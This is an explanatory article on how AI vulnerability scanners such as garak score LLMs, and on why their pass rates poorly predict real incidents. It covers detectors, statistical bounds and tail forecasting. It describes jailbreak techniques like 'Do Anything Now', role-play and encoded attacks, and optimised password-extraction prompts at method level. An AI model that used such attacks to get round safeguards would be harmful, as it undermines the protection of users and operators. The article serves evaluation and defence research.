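# Do Pass Rates on Automated AI Vulnerability Scanners Predict Incidents in Deployment?

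## What AI vulnerability scanners measure and what prediction would require

An AI vulnerability scanner is a program that sends prompts designed to cause misbehaviour to a large language model (LLM), or an application built on one, and counts how often the misbehaviour occurs. Scanners test for abusive text, leaked training data, working malware and susceptibility to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The main result is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that the system resisted. Separate evidence is needed to show that a high pass rate predicts little trouble in use, though buyers, auditors and developers often assume that it does.

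Garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, is one of the most widely used open-source scanners. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe a design borrowed from Nmap, which maps computer networks by sending packets and analysing the replies. The chip maker NVIDIA now maintains the tool. Release 0.18.0 contains more than 190 probes, according to its package description.

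### From prompt to pass rate

A probe is a prompt or scripted exchange that tries to make an AI system fail in one specific way. In garak, a single probe usually contains many prompts aimed at the same failure. For example, the "dan" probes send versions of "Do Anything Now", a widely circulated text that instructs the model to play a character without rules. Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* describes a connector that passes each prompt to the target and stores the replies for scoring. The target can be a bare model or a complete application with filters around it.

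A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak collects several answers to each prompt, five by default. It also sets a default soft cap of 256 prompts per probe, so a probe at the cap yields 1,280 answers.

A detector then scores each answer between 0 and 1. Some detectors only search for strings. The one for "Do Anything Now" looks for the marker "[DAN]", which garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives as an example of a successful jailbreak. Others are machine-learning classifiers that detect features such as toxic language. Both kinds sometimes mislabel an answer. By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a successful attack, or "hit", according to garak's *Scan evaluation*. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the detector labels successful, and the pass rate is one minus that share.

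The threshold is a convention, so the same answers can produce quite different success rates. The red-teaming tool from Strands Agents uses a default of 0.3, which counts an attack as a breach even if the target only engaged with it or leaked part of what the attacker wanted. Its documentation suggests 0.7 for users who want to count only substantial compromise.

Pass rates also depend on the detector, as a small scan in garak's *Reading the results* shows. In July 2023 the developers ran one profanity probe against GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and collected 20 answers. They then ran two word-list detectors on the same answers. The list of animal-related insults matched none, for a pass rate of 100%, while the list of insults about mental disability matched three, for a pass rate of 85%. Each pass rate therefore describes a pairing of probe and detector as much as it describes the target.

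The unit of counting matters too. Suppose a probe has five prompts, sends each one five times, and each prompt gets through once. Five answers in 25 are hits, so the pass rate is 80%, yet every one of the prompts worked. The developers warn in garak's *Reporting* that the pooled figure "understates real risk", because an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. Garak therefore also reports hit@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a prompt is a hit. For a prompt with n answers, of which c are hits,

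hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one hit in five answers, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%.

Red Hat, a business software company, has built a tool on garak that counts successful attacks in another way. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes the tool, a preview feature for customers to run before a model goes into production. The tool first sends each harmful request unchanged, then retries the requests the model refused with increasingly aggressive techniques. Its attack success rate is the share of requests that succeeded under any technique, so a 20% rate from this tool does not measure the same thing as a pooled 20% rate from an ordinary garak scan.

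### How other scanners differ

Many of garak's probes form a static probe suite, a set of prompts that are written before the test and do not change in response to the target's answers. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on the target's responses. Garak includes some adaptive probes, but other tools focus more on adaptive attacks.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared late-2024 versions of four scanners. In Microsoft's PyRIT, one LLM writes the attacks and another judges the replies. An attack can run over many turns, and after each one the judging model decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Giskard gives an LLM a description of the application under test, usually with a list of safety requirements, and the LLM writes attacks suited to that application, so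 a bot for organising workshops gets different prompts from a bot for banking. Promptfoo, another testing tool, offers a range of checks in which a model grades each answer against criteria.

Any of these tools can produce a percentage, but the percentages are not on a common scale because the tools use different attacks and judges, and Giskard's prompts also differ from one target to the next.

### Garak's two summary scores

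Because a raw pass rate gives no idea of what is normal, garak also compares the target with a reference set, or "bag", of other models. The developers choose recent models of varied size, prefer those whose weights anyone can download, and take at most two from any one provider, as garak's *Calibration* explains. They run every probe on all of them and compute the mean pass rate and the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The Z-score is then

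Z = (target's pass rate − mean pass rate) / standard deviation.

A Z-score compares a target with reference models, which may all be weak. A score of 0 is average, and anything above +1 counts as much better than average. If the reference models resist a certain jailbreak 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a target that resists it 55% of the time scores +1.0 despite failing 45% of attempts. On an easier probe with a mean of 96% and a standard deviation of 4 points, a target with a pass rate of 90% scores −1.5.

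The second summary compresses a whole scan into one number from 1.0 to 5.0. To compute it, garak first sorts probes by importance. Garak's developers put probes that suggest an exploitable security problem in Tier 1, and in Tier 2 those where falling behind other models is the main worry. Tier 3 holds probes that matter only in particular settings, and Tier 9 holds duplicates, deprecated probes and the like. The calculation in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* then runs as follows:

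1. Grade each probe-detector pair from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on its pass rate, and again on its Z-score.
2. Keep the lower of the two grades.
3. Group the grades by tier, dropping everything below Tier 2.
4. Take the harmonic mean within each tier, that is, the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This average leans towards the low grades.
5. Average the two tiers, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2.
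6. Round to one decimal place.

The following example uses real kinds of probe and invented grades.

| Probe | Tier | Pass-rate grade | Z-score grade | Grade kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw terminal control codes | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreak | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation of connected software | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Toxic output | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Malware generation | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

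The harmonic mean for Tier 1 is 3 / (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 3.0. For Tier 2 it is 2 / (1/4 + 1/5) = 4.44. The aggregate is (2 × 3.0 + 4.44) / 3 = 3.48, which rounds to 3.5.

A different system with a 3 on all three Tier 1 probes and the same Tier 2 grades would also get 3.5, though it has no failing grade. The aggregate can also change when the target does not change. If the jailbreak probe's Z-score had earned a 4, the aggregate would have been 4.1. If the developers then replaced the reference models with stronger ones, the grade for that Z-score could drop to 2, which would lower the aggregate to 3.5.

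Garak's developers set its grade boundaries from their experience of reading many scans. Only pass rates below 40% count as low, so a jailbreak that works half the time does not result in a low grade. The documentation also proposes a much stricter standard for deployed systems, under which any Tier 1 pass rate below 100% suggests a possible exploitable weakness. Neither standard is based on counting what later happened to systems with a given grade.

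### What the developers say the scores are worth

Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the scanner's results have scientific validity. It says that a higher pass rate on a given probe is better, but that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared because they share no scale. A simple average over all probes, which a summary slide would tend to show, is therefore not meaningful either.

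Garak's scoring guide says "No garak score is stable over time" and describes this as intended. Scores most often get worse as the version number rises. Users should compare aggregates only between scans with the same version and configuration, and the tool prints a checksum to help them confirm the match. *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists releases in May, August and September 2026. A company that updates garak and scans every quarter will therefore often be comparing scores that, according to the guide, should not be compared. Garak's *analyze* documentation also calls the aggregate "lossy and difficult to make comparable". In the scoring guide, the developers warn that relying on the aggregate in place of the full report is always a security risk, and they tell users not to do it or let others do it.

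According to the proposal that introduced the single garak score, people without security training wanted one because they could not tell from dozens of separate results whether a model was good or bad. In *reporting*, leondz (2025) agreed to a single score but refused to make it a percentage, because 100% "sounds like a target is fully secure, but garak can never show this".

Derczynski and colleagues, who built garak, argued from the start that it would be "pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark". They designed it to help a human assessor explore where a system is likely to break. They argued that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities of even one model, and that as developers train against any fixed set of prompts, scores rise while fewer of the prompts still resemble what systems face in the real world.

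Pass rates are nonetheless used as measures of protection, including by NVIDIA, which maintains garak. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports garak scans of a sample chatbot, built on OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct model, with four levels of safeguards, and labels the pass rate a "protection rate". The rate for malware generation rises from 50.2% with no safeguards to 100% with all of them. With all safeguards on, nine of the twelve categories are at 100%, but the "Do Anything Now" category is at only 52.7%, down from 61.3% before NVIDIA added the last layer, which checks inputs and outputs. NVIDIA concludes that the application is safer only with a mix of safeguards, and notes that the experiment did not test whether the safeguards also block legitimate requests.

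Using a scanner to compare four set-ups on the same probes is sensible. But relabelling a 100% pass rate on these malware prompts as "100% protection" makes a prediction about how the chatbot will perform in use, and the experiment did not track the chatbot in deployment.

### Vulnerabilities, successful attacks and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause harm, whether or not anyone has. A successful attack is an attempt that achieves the attacker's aim. An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or an attack on it succeeds.

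One of garak's probes shows how a vulnerability can exist without leading to an incident. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. The package hallucination probe asks for code and checks the recommended names against public package registries. A name missing from the registries is evidence of a vulnerability. For harm to follow, an attacker has to notice which names the model tends to invent, register one of them and upload malicious code under it, and a developer then has to install the package the model suggested. A model could therefore fail this probe for years without an incident, or pass it and still contribute to one by inventing a name that the probe's prompts did not elicit.

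Whether a scanner hit counts as a vulnerability depends on what the system is for. Derczynski and colleagues hold that a model with no policy on what it may produce has no failure mode, so hostile output from it may be bad form but is not a security issue. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, uses the word more loosely, for weaknesses and flaws in AI systems generally. *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs* (Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar) describes a way to turn garak's findings into AVID reports. A report produced this way shows that a scanner elicited something from a model, but not that anyone was harmed.

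Incidents can also have causes that a prompt-based scan does not cover. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not address problems in the wider system, such as code execution and weak access controls. Some incidents also involve no attacker, as when a customer receives bad advice and follows it.

### Reliability and predictive validity

Psychologists and educators have long had to justify using test scores as forecasts, and their terms also apply to AI vulnerability scanners. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements of the same thing agree. A university entrance exam has low reliability if the same applicants take two equivalent versions in the same week and their scores barely agree. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, called the criterion. The exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher scores have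 earned better grades three years later. The criterion is grades for the exam and incidents or failures in the field for a scanner.

A reliable test can still be a poor predictor. Measuring applicants' height, for example, would give almost the same result every time but would predict very little about their grades. Low reliability, however, limits how well a test can predict. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with later grades at 0.7 at most.

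Ranking systems by risk is also different from forecasting how many incidents they will have. An admissions exam might rank applicants almost correctly without showing how many will fail the first year. Estimating that requires data from past cohorts on the failure rate at each score, but the university has grades only for the applicants it admitted. Similarly, a company that releases only systems with high pass rates never learns how the others would have fared, and the systems it can observe differ too little in their scores to show much of a pattern.

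### Three claims a pass rate might support

A developer can scan a chatbot before and after an update to check whether it has regressed. This requires no incident data, only that both scans use the same probes, detectors and settings, and that results vary little enough between runs for a real change to stand out. If the pass rate on a jailbreak probe falls from 95% to 70%, something has probably changed for the worse, and the developer can read the failures in the report. The comparison covers only the behaviour that the probes test.

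When a buyer uses pass rates to compare the safety of two systems, the mix of attacks in the test suite matters. Suppose that half of a suite is attacks hidden in unusual text encodings and half is role-play jailbreaks. System A resists 99% of the encoded attacks and 80% of the role-play attacks, for an overall pass rate of 89.5%. System B resists 85% and 92%, for an overall pass rate of 88.5%. But suppose also that nine in ten attacks are role-play in production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed system handles. Out of 1,000 attacks, 181 would then succeed against A and 87 against B. The scan would have ranked the systems in the wrong order, even though all its measurements were correct. The comparison holds only if one system does better on every kind of attack that matters or the suite resembles what attackers really send.

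The claim that this system will have few incidents requires the most evidence. The expected number of incidents involving an attacker over a period is the number of attempts at each kind of attack times its chance of success, summed over all kinds. A scan estimates the chance of success for the kinds of attack it contains. It does not measure the number of attempts, which is part of the system's exposure (the amount of use or attack it receives). Even if a 99% pass rate held exactly in deployment, a system that faces 10,000 attempts a month would have about 100 successful attacks a month, while one that faces ten attempts a month would have about one a year.

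The sum also includes kinds of attack that the suite does not test. How much they matter depends on the scanner's recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that it finds. If recall is low, a clean scan gives false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety that the result does not justify. Recall is hard to measure for an AI system because nobody has a full list of the system's vulnerabilities. Experience could still support the claim, much as it does for the exam. Somebody would have to scan many systems before release, record their incidents and exposure afterwards, and find that the systems with higher pass rates had fewer incidents for the same amount of use.

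## What a clean scan can prove statistically

Even without such records, we can use a clean scan, one in which no attack succeeded, to calculate an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed. The limit is higher than a 100% pass rate suggests, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all prompts of some kind, and a tester draws n of those prompts independently and at random. The system resists any one of them with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean scan would happen only 5% of the time:

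(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The short form, 3/n, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper bound the rule of three.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a scan of that size, with one prompt per probe, finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system at that bound would fail on about 57 of 10,000 similar hostile prompts, but the scan is also consistent with a system that would fail on none. Halving the bound takes about twice as many probes, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 probes with no failures.

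Doctors have long used the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. Drug companies apply it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. That absence does not show that the drug is free of the effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out.

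The bound is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate causes errors. Regulators advise drug companies to use 3/n for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, which, according to the same review, can make those effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns against using 95% upper bounds in later predictions or decisions to be cautious. With scanners, the mistake would be easy to make when comparing products. A system with 5,200 clean probes has a bound ten times lower than a system with 520, but the two may differ only in how much they were tested.

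### Attackers who keep trying

A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, which is below the ceiling, would pass all 520 probes about 7% of the time. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 0.5% per try, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 100 tries and 99% in 1,000.

This calculation applies to an attacker who draws a new prompt from the same pool each time. An attacker who repeats a single prompt may succeed less often, because a 0.5% average can come from a few prompts that always work and many that never do. But a prompt that failed once may still work later, because a model's answers vary.

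*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of getting a harmful answer. The study sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When only the most predictable answer to each request was counted, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

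Some of those hits may be mistakes by the detector, a model that graded every answer. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would flag 63% of requests at least once. The lower rate for Olmo-3-7B, 17.9%, suggests that the detector made fewer errors than that, at least on that model's refusals.

### When a clean scan is strong evidence

The rule of three describes a worst case. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean scan should reassure someone who suspects a system is unsafe. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check the arithmetic.

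The calculation compares two possible failure rates, a worrying rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean scan at the worrying rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the scan gave no information, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. The updated odds that the system has the worrying rate are the starting odds multiplied by Λ. The results below assume 520 clean probes and a starting probability of 50% that the system has the worrying rate.

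| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Chance of a clean scan at the worrying rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

The clean scan almost rules out a failure rate of 1%, but it is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a system with that rate would still pass 59% of the time. Choosing a different comparison would not make the evidence much stronger, since the likelihood ratio is 0.59 even when the alternative is a flawless system, which would always pass.

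Kaur turns the formula around to find the lowest worrying rate about which a clean scan of a given size is informative. To cut the odds by a factor F, the rate must be at least about

2 ln(F) / n.

A clean result on 520 probes can cut the odds of a worrying failure rate tenfold only if that rate is at least 0.9%, and twofold only if it is at least 0.27%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as an example of the most that a tester could run. Even a clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds of a worrying rate if that rate is below about one in 70,000. Kaur argues that for rarer failures, developers should stop asking for bigger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

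Kaur is equally critical of people who dismiss safety tests as nearly worthless. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect common failures. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that a scan finds no failures is below 5% with 299 prompts and about 1% with 458.

Kaur also calculates that, when the worrying failure rate is 1%, a clean scan of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. A single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly, because a system with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail on about five of the 520 prompts and one with a 0.5% rate on two or three. If the worrying rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean scan.

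The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that the odds of the system being unsafe start even. Kaur shows that those odds must fall a hundredfold before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean prompts for a worrying failure rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

A tester can also get more evidence from each attempt by choosing an attack that succeeds much more often on unsafe systems than on acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, it provides about as much evidence that the system is acceptable as 4,400 clean prompts would at a worrying rate of 0.1%. If the campaign broke 90% of both, its failure would provide no evidence. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't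 prove that a test is good. The tester also has to run the test on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5% when the true failure rate is 1%. None is large enough when the true rate is 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts.

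Comparing two systems takes more prompts than checking one. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%, and even with the largest of the eight suites it is only 59.3%.

Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite, so the audit does not rank the suites by quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all of them, based on sparse published estimates. Two of the suites are not designed to provoke harm. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The contrast between 1% and 0.01% would hold under any reasonable change in these assumptions, but the exact percentages would change.

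### Near-duplicate probes

So far each probe has counted as an independent draw. In practice, authors of test suites often write a modest number of templates and reword them many times. A system that resists one version of a role-play jailbreak will probably resist the next version too, so the second result adds little. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

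effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of probes in each family of near-duplicates and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 probes per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 probes carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%, which means roughly 200 successes in 10,000 similar hostile prompts instead of 57. If the probes in each family always succeeded or failed together, the 520 would count as about 21, and the bound would be about 13%.

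Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation statistically for published bounds. Both approaches imply that correlated probes make a false all-clear more likely.

Several answers to the same prompt are also related, so they are not fully independent tests. If all 1,280 answers from a garak probe at the default cap are clean, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the failure rate, while counting only the 256 prompts gives 1.2%. The right bound is between the two, before allowing for prompts that resemble each other.

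Published results often omit the information readers need to make the adjustment. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. The card reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt, so readers cannot work out the failure rate per response. That rate is closer to what users would experience.

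Kaur proposes a reporting template to fix this. For each category of harm, the developer would state the unit of counting, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within families, the upper bound, and the strongest claim the test supports. If the suspected failure rate is too low for any affordable test, the developer would say so and name the other evidence. Most of this costs nothing to report. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of failures and trials, and none with enough information to judge the correlation.

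### Failures of a different kind

A clean scan, however many probes it uses, cannot bound the failure rate on inputs unlike the probes. For example, a chatbot might refuse every harmful request in English and obey every harmful request in Zulu. A million English probes would produce a clean scan and bound the failure rate at three in a million, but that bound would apply only to requests in English. Kaur argues more generally that the inputs that cause failures may make up almost none of the test and a large share of real use. A clean scan therefore supports a claim about deployment only if there is a separate reason to think that the test inputs resemble those in deployment.

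Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had an LLM reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, as different users might, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 28%. That case is extreme, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude in every model they tested.

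The measured rate of a behavior also depends on how the tester generates prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. Their estimates for the same model varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating any of them as the rate in deployment.

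Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and another public suite, HarmBench, resemble each other more than they resemble real user queries. The comparison used 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a similarity scale based on shared words, prompts within the suites scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the user queries. On a scale based on meaning, the scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

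A threefold gap is unsurprising, since the suites consist of attacks and most users are not attacking anything. The comparison shows that the suites do not represent ordinary use. It is still unknown whether they resemble what real attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could answer this. But Kaur found that the two suites were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so they are unlikely to both be representative samples of the same attacks.

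A close overall match between the scan's inputs and the deployment's would not be enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, provided the deployment is large enough. A tiny fraction of dangerous inputs hardly affects the overall comparison, but in a large deployment some will turn up.

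### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A tester whose prompts do match deployment can learn more from them than a count of failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses in a small test to forecast the worst failures among many more queries. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refused may still have a probability of one in 1,000.
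2. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), so that very small probabilities are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the extended line gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

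The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Many distributions, but not all, have tails that follow such a line.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an LLM write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

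The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they give false assurance. The average error was a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests counted only one specific sentence as a harmful answer, and its probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment was closer to real use because it sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

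An ordinary clean scan does not provide the data for such a forecast. With five answers per prompt and no hits, every estimated probability is zero, so there is no line to fit. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduced this to about 500 by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their technique requires the model's weights, which a buyer of a closed commercial system does not have.

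Jones and colleagues assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and they suggest building test sets from past usage, much as later forecasts from production traffic do. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk on unseen queries accurately, but under easy conditions. They split their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the simulated deployment.

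The method did worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, another collection of real conversations. For each of eleven models, they used 44 prompts to forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Every model's forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These ratios may not hold for other tests, because 44 prompts is a small test set and an offensive first word is a mild failure.

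A small sample can miss a rare and dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the results on ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to the optimised ones.

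They then deliberately broke the same-distribution assumption by drawing test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the other families. The squared error of the forecasts more than quadrupled, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores stay close to the forecast line. This greatly improved forecasts on new prompts, but they tested it only on the kinds of prompts included in the training.

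## Whether the same system gets the same score twice

The bound on a clean scan assumes that the detector labels every answer correctly. But detectors often disagree, so a system can get very different pass rates for the same answers. This inconsistency limits how well a pass rate can predict anything.

### How noise limits prediction

Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between systems' scores that comes from true differences. Incident records contain error too, because companies overlook some incidents and a system with few incidents may just have been lucky. If the errors in the scores and the records are unrelated, then

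observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of incident records).

The true correlation is at most 1, so the correlation that a study can expect to observe is at most the square root of the product of the test's reliability and the incident records' reliability. If the incident records are perfectly reliable, this limit is the square root of the test's reliability alone.

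If pass rates had a reliability of 0.5 and incident records 0.6 (both figures are invented), the correlation between them could not exceed √0.30, or about 0.55. Even if a system's true resistance to attack completely determined its true incident rate, pass rates would account for only 30% of the variation in recorded incidents. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study would observe a correlation of about 0.33.

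Only errors that differ between systems lower the correlation. A detector that adds five points to every system's attack success rate doesn't change how the systems rank, but it misleads anyone who takes the rates at face value.

### Changing only the detector

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much garak's results depend on the detector. They ran version 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with the models' randomness set to zero and up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories. Three runs per model produced about 23,000 answers. They labeled each answer twice, once with garak's default detector and once with Grok-4.1, an LLM given a general rubric for judging attacks, so any difference between the labels came from the detectors.

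The researchers called a category unstable if the two labels differed on more than 5% of its answers. By that measure, 22 of the 25 categories were unstable, and in six of them the labels differed on more than half of the answers. The "continuation" probes, which test whether a model will complete an offensive word, were the most stable, with disagreement on 1.3% of answers. The "misleading" probes, which try to get a model to endorse a false claim, were the least stable, at 97%. A text search can find an offensive word, but judging whether an answer endorses a false claim requires interpreting the answer.

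By the researchers' count, 82% of garak's built-in detectors follow fixed rules. One searches for stock refusal phrases from old ChatGPT conversations. According to garak's documentation, it counts the attack as successful if it finds none, so a model that refuses in different words fails.

To find out which detector was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels. The default detectors' labels matched GPT-5.2's 72% of the time and Grok-4.1's matched 89% of the time, though the gap varied widely by category.

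| Attack category | Default detector's agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreak | 66% | 92% |
| Package hallucination | 90% | 96% |
| Raw terminal control codes | 89% | 89% |
| Replay of training data | 88% | 79% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |

The low figure for malware generation, 21%, is a reason for caution about the 100% "protection rate" that NVIDIA reported in that category. NVIDIA scanned a different model and may have used a different detector, so the 21% does not apply to its result, but someone should read a sample of the answers before relying on the 100% rate.

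The default detectors did slightly or clearly better in four categories, including the replay of training data. Neither detector did well on controversial topics, which suggests that the probes don't define success clearly. Erez and colleagues propose rewriting or removing such probes.

Using a better detector, Grok-4.1, for every category added only about $5 to the cost of a scan. Two other LLMs, GPT-4o and Phi-4, also beat the default detectors, at 85% and 82%. A majority vote of the three reached 88%, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone.

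The accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which also makes mistakes. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are both language models working from general rubrics, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which would inflate Grok-4.1's accuracy figure. As a check, the study's first author labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. But 200 answers is only about eight per category, and one person's labels can't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

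The overall ranking of the detectors would stay the same even if 7% of GPT-5.2's labels were wrong. In the worst case, where those errors all count for a detector or all count against it, the default detectors' true accuracy would be between 65% and 79%, and Grok-4.1's between 82% and 96%. The figures for single categories are less certain.

Erez and colleagues also found that the uncertainty in a success rate depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar for all three target models. This is mildly encouraging for rankings, because an error that affects all systems alike can leave them in the right order, but three models are too few to rely on this finding.

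### Earlier evidence from four scanners

Earlier work found the same problem in garak and other scanners. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand to check the detectors in garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, Meta's test suite for models that write code. They found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. Garak's worst result was a reported success rate of 23% with a margin of error of 26 points.

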